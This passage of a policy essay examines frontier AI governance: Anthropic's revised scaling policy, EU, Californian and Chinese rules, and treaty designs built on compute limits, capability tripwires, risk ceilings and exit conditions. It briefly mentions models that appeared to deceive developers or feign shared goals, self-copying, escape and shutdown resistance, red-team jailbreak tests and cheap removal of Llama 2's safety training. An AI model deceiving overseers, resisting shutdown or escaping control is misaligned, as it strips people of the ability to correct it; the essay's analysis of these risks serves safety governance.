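Anthropic promised more openness in return. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and sets public safety goals that it calls nonbinding. In October 2026 it reported meeting one goal early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges its own progress toward them.

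### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results had made a weak case for other companies and governments to act, and US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to provide, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

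Its main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This may be true, but it assumes that the company's presence at the frontier makes AI safer overall, which every developer can believe about itself.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on its own judgment of which arguments are reasonable. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a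 model made little difference. That argument is plausible, but it looked convenient because Anthropic made the change in the same month it activated ASL-3.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar ones. The writer concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong says employees explicitly told him more than a dozen times that it was.

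The footnote in version 2.2 supports the defence, but anyone outside the company who relied on what employees told them had reason to feel misled. A treaty would have to state its exceptions where everyone would see them, since governments would base their own decisions on the promise.

### Have we already crossed the tripwires of 2020?

Some critics of AI companies think looking only at written commitments is too generous. They propose retroactive commitments, under which developers would act as if they had written tripwires several years ago. They argue that in 2020, people might have agreed to pause if an AI appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. The critics conclude that developers should pause until safety researchers at least agree on what safeguards are needed, and then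 put those safeguards in place.

The argument describes a real danger, because people get used to each new ability, and a model that would have alarmed them in 2020 seems ordinary by the time it arrives. Supporters also say developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, so it doesn't matter much whether a model has definitely crossed a line.

One objection to capability tripwires is that early ones were often in the wrong place. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this tripwire to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first chosen required ASL-3 safeguards. A halt at GPT-2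 would also have been premature.

This reply is convincing for some tripwires, but a developer can make it about any of them. The claim about 2020 is also hard to test, because we are guessing what people would have written then. A treaty could reduce the problem by recording the reason for each tripwire when governments adopt it. For example, if a tripwire for self-copying assumed that nobody could shut down the copies, a proposal to raise it would need evidence that someone now can, and not only evidence that models had reached the tripwire.

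### From company policies to law

The EU has made risk tiers part of its regulation of the most powerful general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it covers are binding. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with those duties, and those that don't sign it must show this another way.

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the code requires a developer to have a framework before putting a model on the market. The framework must cover attacks with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and it should define tiers of systemic risk based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what current models can do, and the developer must estimate when it might have a model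 that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The developer must also run lighter tests at agreed trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute.

The developer also sets acceptance criteria, which determine whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. This lets a regulator examine what would otherwise be only a promise, but the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission could fine developers of these models from August 2026.

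California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements.

These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own policy, but they also give it a reason to promise less. A regulator can prove a breach much more easily if the company pledged to stop training at a definite test score than if it pledged to consider appropriate measures.

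In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in July 2025 that is closer to a hybrid limit, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model near a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a red line can face restrictions on its development or release. Existing Chinese rules mostly concern content and ordinary security, and Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make frameworks for catastrophic risk compulsory. Negotiators would at least find the same basic idea in China, Europe and the United States.

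### What a treaty would fix, and what it would inherit

Several of these problems come from leaving companies in charge. A treaty could set common thresholds, require every developer to publish a framework and prevent companies from rewriting tripwires that their models were approaching. It would also weaken the argument about careless competitors, at least among countries that joined. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. In a separate policy proposal, it supports binding duties under a government agency "with the authority to act on the results".

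Government evaluators would still face ambiguous tests, because they would depend on the same science. If a treaty required proof that a model had crossed a tripwire, many dangerous models might stay legal for months or years. It would be better to copy Anthropic's older rule, which treated a model as having crossed the tripwire unless the company could show otherwise. This would make the treaty stricter than it looked, since its duties would begin at the capability level where tests could no longer rule out a crossing.

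Confidentiality could be a bigger problem under a treaty. Anthropic showed METR evidence that the company would not publish because it might help competitors. Governments would be even more reluctant to show such evidence to inspectors from a rival state.

Revisions would be slower too. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, and some of the changes corrected mistakes. Dozens of governments could not negotiate that quickly, so they might be stuck with a badly placed tripwire for years. Slow revision would at least make it harder for a developer in a hurry to weaken a well-placed one.

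A treaty also would not create safeguards that nobody knows how to build. If developers were required to defend against the most capable state attackers and could not, governments would have to enforce a halt or relax the rule. Company policies have so far provided no evidence of which they would choose.

Missing safeguards, such as the lack of filters on contractors' chats, should be easier to deal with, because inspectors can check whether a filter is running. If filters failed to run on 1% of conversations, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one unfiltered conversation. But the sample would have to include conversations with contractors and employees as well as customers.

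## How the tiers fit together in a complete design

Two governments could agree on a prohibition, a ceiling and a set of tripwires and still disagree about whether a particular AI system is legal. One might think a very low risk estimate exempts a system from the prohibition, or that a system nobody can assess is legal until someone proves it dangerous. A treaty has to settle such questions in advance, and the published designs cover only some of them.

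### Three published designs

The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts AI systems into five tiers, numbered 0 to 4. For the lower four, assessors count how many of three strengths a system has: autonomy (it can carry out long tasks with little supervision), generality (it can do many kinds of task, including some it wasn't trained for) and intelligence (it matches human experts). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, so it belongs in Tier 1. Tier 4 depends only on computing power.

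Scholefield and colleagues reviewed other proposals and recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with no standing ban. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would set a compute threshold and audit every model above it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* deals mainly with who may use a system. Anyone could use AI made for learning, users of more capable research systems might have to register, and only vetted organisations could use frontier AI. There is also a capability boundary above these three tiers, which nobody may cross.

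| | Future of Life Institute | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MAIAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Using more than 10^27 FLOP for training or 10^20 FLOP per second to run a system, until states agree to lift the cap | Nothing in advance, but development pauses if assessors find an unacceptable risk | Building or deploying any system above the capability boundary |
| What it quantifies | The risk of major harm, for systems with two of the three strengths | Risk levels in a developer's safety argument, if the institutes ask for them | The expected risk from a system's users, which must stay within a set tolerance |
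| Trigger | Computing power and the number of strengths | A compute threshold, perhaps with other measures | The highest rating on four scales |
| Who decides | National authorities, but lifting the cap takes an international agreement | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing their decisions | Regulators, preferably through independent evaluators |

The Future of Life Institute's design is in one respect closer to a hybrid limit than CIGI's framework convention is, because a lower risk estimate cannot move a system out of the design's top tier. But the design's training cap is 1,000 times higher than the one in the draft superintelligence agreement.

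The institute's rule for Tier 3, which covers systems with all three strengths, may amount to a second ban. Developers would have to prove mathematically that such a system stays under control and will never resist being turned off, and Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable. In early 2025 the institute placed OpenAI's o3 model in Tier 2, but leading models can now also work through long tasks on their own, which would probably put them in Tier 3. Only Tier 2 has a numerical ceiling, so the ceiling might no longer apply to the most capable models.

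None of the three designs gives a figure for its ceiling, and their nuclear precedents do not establish one. According to the Future of Life Institute, an American nuclear plant must be shown to have an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American regulator's goal of less than one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor core.

### When the tiers conflict

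MAIAM has the clearest rule for conflicting ratings. Assessors rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier, so a harmless purpose cannot lower it. Suppose a tutoring system for schools has a Tier 1 purpose and Tier 2 general capability. If it can also act for long periods on accounts that teachers entrust to it, its autonomy puts it in Tier 3.

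This rule makes it hard for a dangerous system to avoid Tier 3. If assessors using any one scale miss 20% of the systems that belong in Tier 3, and their errors are independent, only 1 such system in 625 gets past all four scales. It also produces more false alarms. If each scale wrongly puts 5% of Tier 2 systems in Tier 3, again independently, about 19% of Tier 2 systems end up there.

A hybrid limit must require every system to obey all the prohibitions and also meet the ceiling. If a low risk estimate could overrule a prohibition, the top tier would be only advisory.

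National regulators can also disagree with each other. In the Future of Life Institute's design, the authorities in every country where people can use a system must approve its release, but only the developer's home authority must approve the training of a Tier 3 system. If the model escaped during training, countries that would have refused permission would share the danger. An international limit should therefore require more countries to consent to the most dangerous training.

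### Who has to prove what

Scholefield and colleagues leave a gap in their treaty. They want the AI safety institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. If an audit is inconclusive, neither condition holds, and the developer could argue that it may continue.

Proposals also differ on who should carry the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous, so he wants tests that would persuade sceptics, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence that their models are safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. Miotti and Wasil accept that developers cannot yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions, and suggest that regulators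 may have to rely on broader risk assessments.

The choice has a large effect on a numerical ceiling. An example is the earlier ceiling of 0.0001 added attacks a year with the same uncertainty, where the 95th percentile is ten times the central estimate and the 5th percentile is a tenth of it.

- If the developer must show with 95% confidence that a model is under the ceiling, the central estimate can be no higher than 0.00001.
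- If the regulator must show with 95% confidence that the model is over the ceiling, it cannot act until the central estimate reaches 0.001.

Shifting the burden therefore changes the effective limit by a factor of 100, even though the ceiling written in the treaty stays the same.

For prohibitions, the burden of proof depends on what the rule forbids. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the international debate on red lines is mostly about capabilities. Under that approach, developers would have to show before release that a model lacks a forbidden capability. The prohibitions in the jurisdictions it surveyed mostly concern uses, and only about half of those include a way of detecting breaches. A ban on a use normally leaves the government to find the offender and prove the case.

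Developers can bear the burden of proof while others check their figures. Some experts at the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues wanted developers to produce the basic risk model and outside evaluators to challenge it with independent information. Participants also concluded that an organisation that has worked for a developer should not later audit it. Regulators could assign auditors at random so that developers could not choose lenient ones.

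### Estimates too uncertain to use

Sometimes the evidence is too poor for either side to prove anything. Under MAIAM, a system not yet shown to be safe then gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until its developer supplies the evidence. This gives the developer a reason to do the research. But the only thing above Tier 3 is the capability boundary, so a hybrid limit that copied this rule could temporarily ban a Tier 3 system for lack of evidence.

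A temporary ban may be right for AI that could escape human control, because data on that risk are scarce and the harm could be permanent. Applying such a ban to every risk might stop most frontier AI.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) accepts poor estimates more readily, arguing that imprecise and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with the rough figures they have.

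A treaty could specify in advance how imprecise a risk estimate can be. One method that Jackson and colleagues discuss is to vary the inputs to a risk model across their plausible ranges and see how much the result changes. If the estimated risk stays under the ceiling every time, the estimate is probably good enough, even if nobody knows the exact risk. If small changes to the inputs move the estimate across the ceiling, regulators should treat the system's safety as unproven.

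### Exceptions

Proposals differ most on whether to exempt an international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would forbid all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory, and ideally their treaty would also cover military models.

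Whether exempting a laboratory makes sense depends on the danger. If the main worry is that terrorists will misuse a model, a secure laboratory with few users removes most of the risk. If the worry is that the model will escape, a laboratory could cause the same catastrophe as a company, though it might work more carefully without rivals.

A treaty that allowed exceptions for emergencies, like the "exceptional reasons" in British safety law, could require the other parties to consent beforehand.

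### Moving between tiers

A system can become more dangerous without further training. MAIAM rates autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it runs. If a developer connects an unchanged model to outside tools and lets it work for long periods, its rating could rise from 0 to 3. That pushes it towards Tier 3 even if its capability scores alone would put it in Tier 2.

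As with tripwires, regulators should reassess a system when the facts behind its rating change. To notice such changes, they need a list of the assumptions behind each estimate and the evidence for them, as Jackson and colleagues suggest.

Moves to a stricter tier should take effect at once, while moves to a looser one should wait for a review. But moving a model to a stricter tier achieves little once people have downloaded it, because regulators cannot recall the copies. Safeguards can also be removed from downloaded models. MAIAM cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Developers therefore need to assess how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards before they publish the model file.

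### Three systems under one limit

Suppose a treaty contains three rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP.
- A model that reaches a tripwire may add at most 0.0001 attacks a year that kill more than 1,000 people, measured at the 95th percentile.
- A model below every tripwire needs no risk estimate.

Three developers apply for permission.

System A would take 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train. Its developer estimates a 1 in 10 million chance per year that A would escape control and kill everyone. Regulators refuse permission to train it without considering the estimate.

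System B, the model from the earlier example of terrorist attacks, has reached a tripwire. With safeguards, it adds 0.00009 attacks a year on the central estimate and 0.0009 at the 95th percentile. It fails because the treaty applies the ceiling to the 95th percentile, though it would pass on the central estimate. The developer may improve the safeguards and apply again, or regulators could restrict access, as MAIAM would. If the risk falls in proportion to the number of people who can use B, allowing a ninth of the planned users would bring the risk down to the ceiling.

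System C summarises railway timetables. Standard tests put it below every tripwire, so its developer may release it without estimating any probability.

| System | Estimated risk per year | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million of killing everyone | Compute limit | Refused |
| B | 0.00009 attacks (central), 0.0009 (95th percentile) | Risk ceiling | Fails, but would pass on the central estimate |
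| C | None required | Tripwires | Allowed |

C carries some risk, but the treaty requires risk estimates only for models like B, on the assumption that a model with abilities as weak as C's cannot do catastrophic harm.

### Why the banned system looks safer

On these figures, A's catastrophe is 900 times less likely than one of B's attacks. Yet B's developer can try again and A's cannot.

Part of the anomaly comes from comparing harms of very different sizes. With a world population of 8 billion, A's expected toll is 800 deaths a year, compared with 0.09 for B if each attack kills 1,000 people. A treaty could lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, as British inspectors once did for chemical plants. The ceiling on the risk of killing everyone would then be about 1 in 80 billion per year, and A would exceed it by a factor of 8,000.

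A's developer could come back with an estimate of 1 in 100 billion. Defenders of the ban would reply that nobody should trust such a number, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

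Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts a risk at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in top journals.

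Physicists faced the same problem with the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the collider would create a disastrous black hole. The chance of an error in the reasoning must be far greater.

Critics of the ban can answer that B's estimate may also be flawed, since it depends on similar experts and methods. Suppose each developer's argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed. If A's argument is flawed, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100. If B's argument is flawed, the safeguards do not work and B adds 0.009 attacks a year.

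| System | Developer's central estimate | After allowing for a flaw | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | About 1,000 times |
| B | 0.00009 | 0.00018 | About 2 times |

The critics are right that the doubt affects B, because it pushes even B's central estimate over the ceiling. But it only doubles B's risk, whereas almost all of A's corrected risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so A's original estimate hardly affects the result. Ord and colleagues point out that the correction matters much less when the estimated risk is already fairly high.

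The result depends on my invented figures for flawed arguments. Someone who thought A would be nearly harmless even if its developer had made a mistake would calculate a much lower risk. For B, police and intelligence records give at least some idea of how often terrorists attempt attacks, but nobody has comparable records for A.

Defenders can also take the argument too far, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe so large that even a minute chance of it would seem to justify a ban. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies to this objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. But A's developer claims they are tiny, so the case for refusing A depends on experts who put the risk much higher, and on the lack of a reliable way to show that they are wrong.

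Any sharp boundary will also treat some nearly identical systems differently. A model trained with 0.99 × 10^27 FLOP could get permission while one trained with 1.01 × 10^27 could not. MAIAM avoids this by reducing permitted access as capability rises, until no access is permitted at the boundary. A hybrid limit could similarly apply a stricter ceiling to systems just outside a prohibited class.

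### How a ban ends

Most proposed limits on AI development are meant to end eventually, because broad limits also prevent useful work. But some would be permanent, such as the ban on superintelligence that US lawmakers proposed in September 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end an agreement entirely. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, missile defences, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for doing so. They mostly set out how a single state may leave. A treaty with no provision for ending can still end if all its parties consent.

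Finke rates possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. In the table, accuracy means how well meeting a condition indicates that the risk has fallen, and verifiability means how easily states can tell whether it has been met.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Developers can prepare to resume the moment it ends |
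| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants the ban to continue could cause one |
| States have created a joint AI project | Medium | High | States may never agree to create it |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced far enough | High | Medium | States may disagree about what is enough |

The last condition is the most accurate, but someone has to decide when states have met it. Finke suggests that a council of experts could estimate the chance of, say, human extinction over 25 years of unrestricted AI development. As the paper words this test, the agreement would end if it substantially reduced the risk, which is when it would be most useful. The wording is probably a slip. A sensible test would end the agreement once lifting it would add little risk.

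Governments might reject the council's verdict even if they trusted its members. One government may worry most about AI escaping human control and another about mass unemployment. They may also be willing to accept more or less risk than the council. Companies that expect to profit from new models would try to satisfy the test whether or not the danger had passed, and a country whose developers had fallen behind might want the ban to last until they caught up. States that foresee such disputes may refuse to join an agreement that lets the council decide.

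The council could instead check whether researchers had solved a list of problems that the parties chose in advance. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. A solution might be a proof that a certain kind of AI cannot produce harmful output. Mathematicians could check the proof, but governments would first have to agree on which problems mattered.

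Practical tests are easier to design but can give false reassurance. In one that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful content. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all ten. In an open challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a ban had been set to end when no tester could succeed on all ten, the original test would have ended it too early.

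Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. The notice period is meant to let the members stay ahead, since developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months.

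The default when states disagree may matter more than these dates. Finke's plan requires agreement to extend the limits, so a state that wants them to end may only have to withhold its consent. The Future of Life Institute's plan keeps the cap until states agree to lift it, which lets a state preserve the cap by refusing. Keeping the cap by default is safer if the harm would be irreversible, but it may discourage governments from signing.

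### When the exit test is a probability

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft agreement that would halt development until it can proceed without the risks the agreement is meant to prevent. If that means no risk at all, development may never resume. If some risk is acceptable, someone has to decide how small it must be.

Suppose the parties agree to lift the compute limit once the risk of catastrophe from models above it is below 1 in 1 million per year. A's developer already has an estimate of 1 in 10 million, and could demand that the limit end immediately. The prohibition would then have become a ceiling on risk, and the parties would again be arguing about whether to believe the estimate.

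An exit test still has some advantages over an ordinary ceiling. The council would assess a whole class of systems, so no single company's product would depend on the result, and the ban would stay in force while the question was debated. But the probability would be just as hard to estimate.

Decisions based on proofs or expert judgement still depend on a numerical ceiling for the remaining risk. A proof that harm is impossible could contain a mistake or depend on a false assumption, so the parties would have to decide how much chance of that they could accept. An expert who votes to lift the ban has decided that the remaining risk is small enough, even without writing down a figure. Two experts who both put the risk at 1 in 100,000 could still vote differently if one would accept 1 in 1,000 and the other only 1 in a million.

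The parties could make the test more reliable by asking for several independent arguments instead of one very low estimate. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument reduces the chance of being misled if it is independent of the first. In A's case, one argument with a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed leaves a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000. Two independent, equally reliable arguments would leave a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000,000. A treaty could require a mathematical proof from one team and a long record of failed attacks from another. The benefit disappears if both arguments depend on the same mistaken assumption.

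Finke argues that a compute limit needs an exit because computing power is only a proxy for risk, and that states might instead restrict AI that can replicate itself or carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. A ban that described the danger directly in this way might not need an exit. It would allow harmless large models, but it would be as hard to define and test for as any other ban on a capability.
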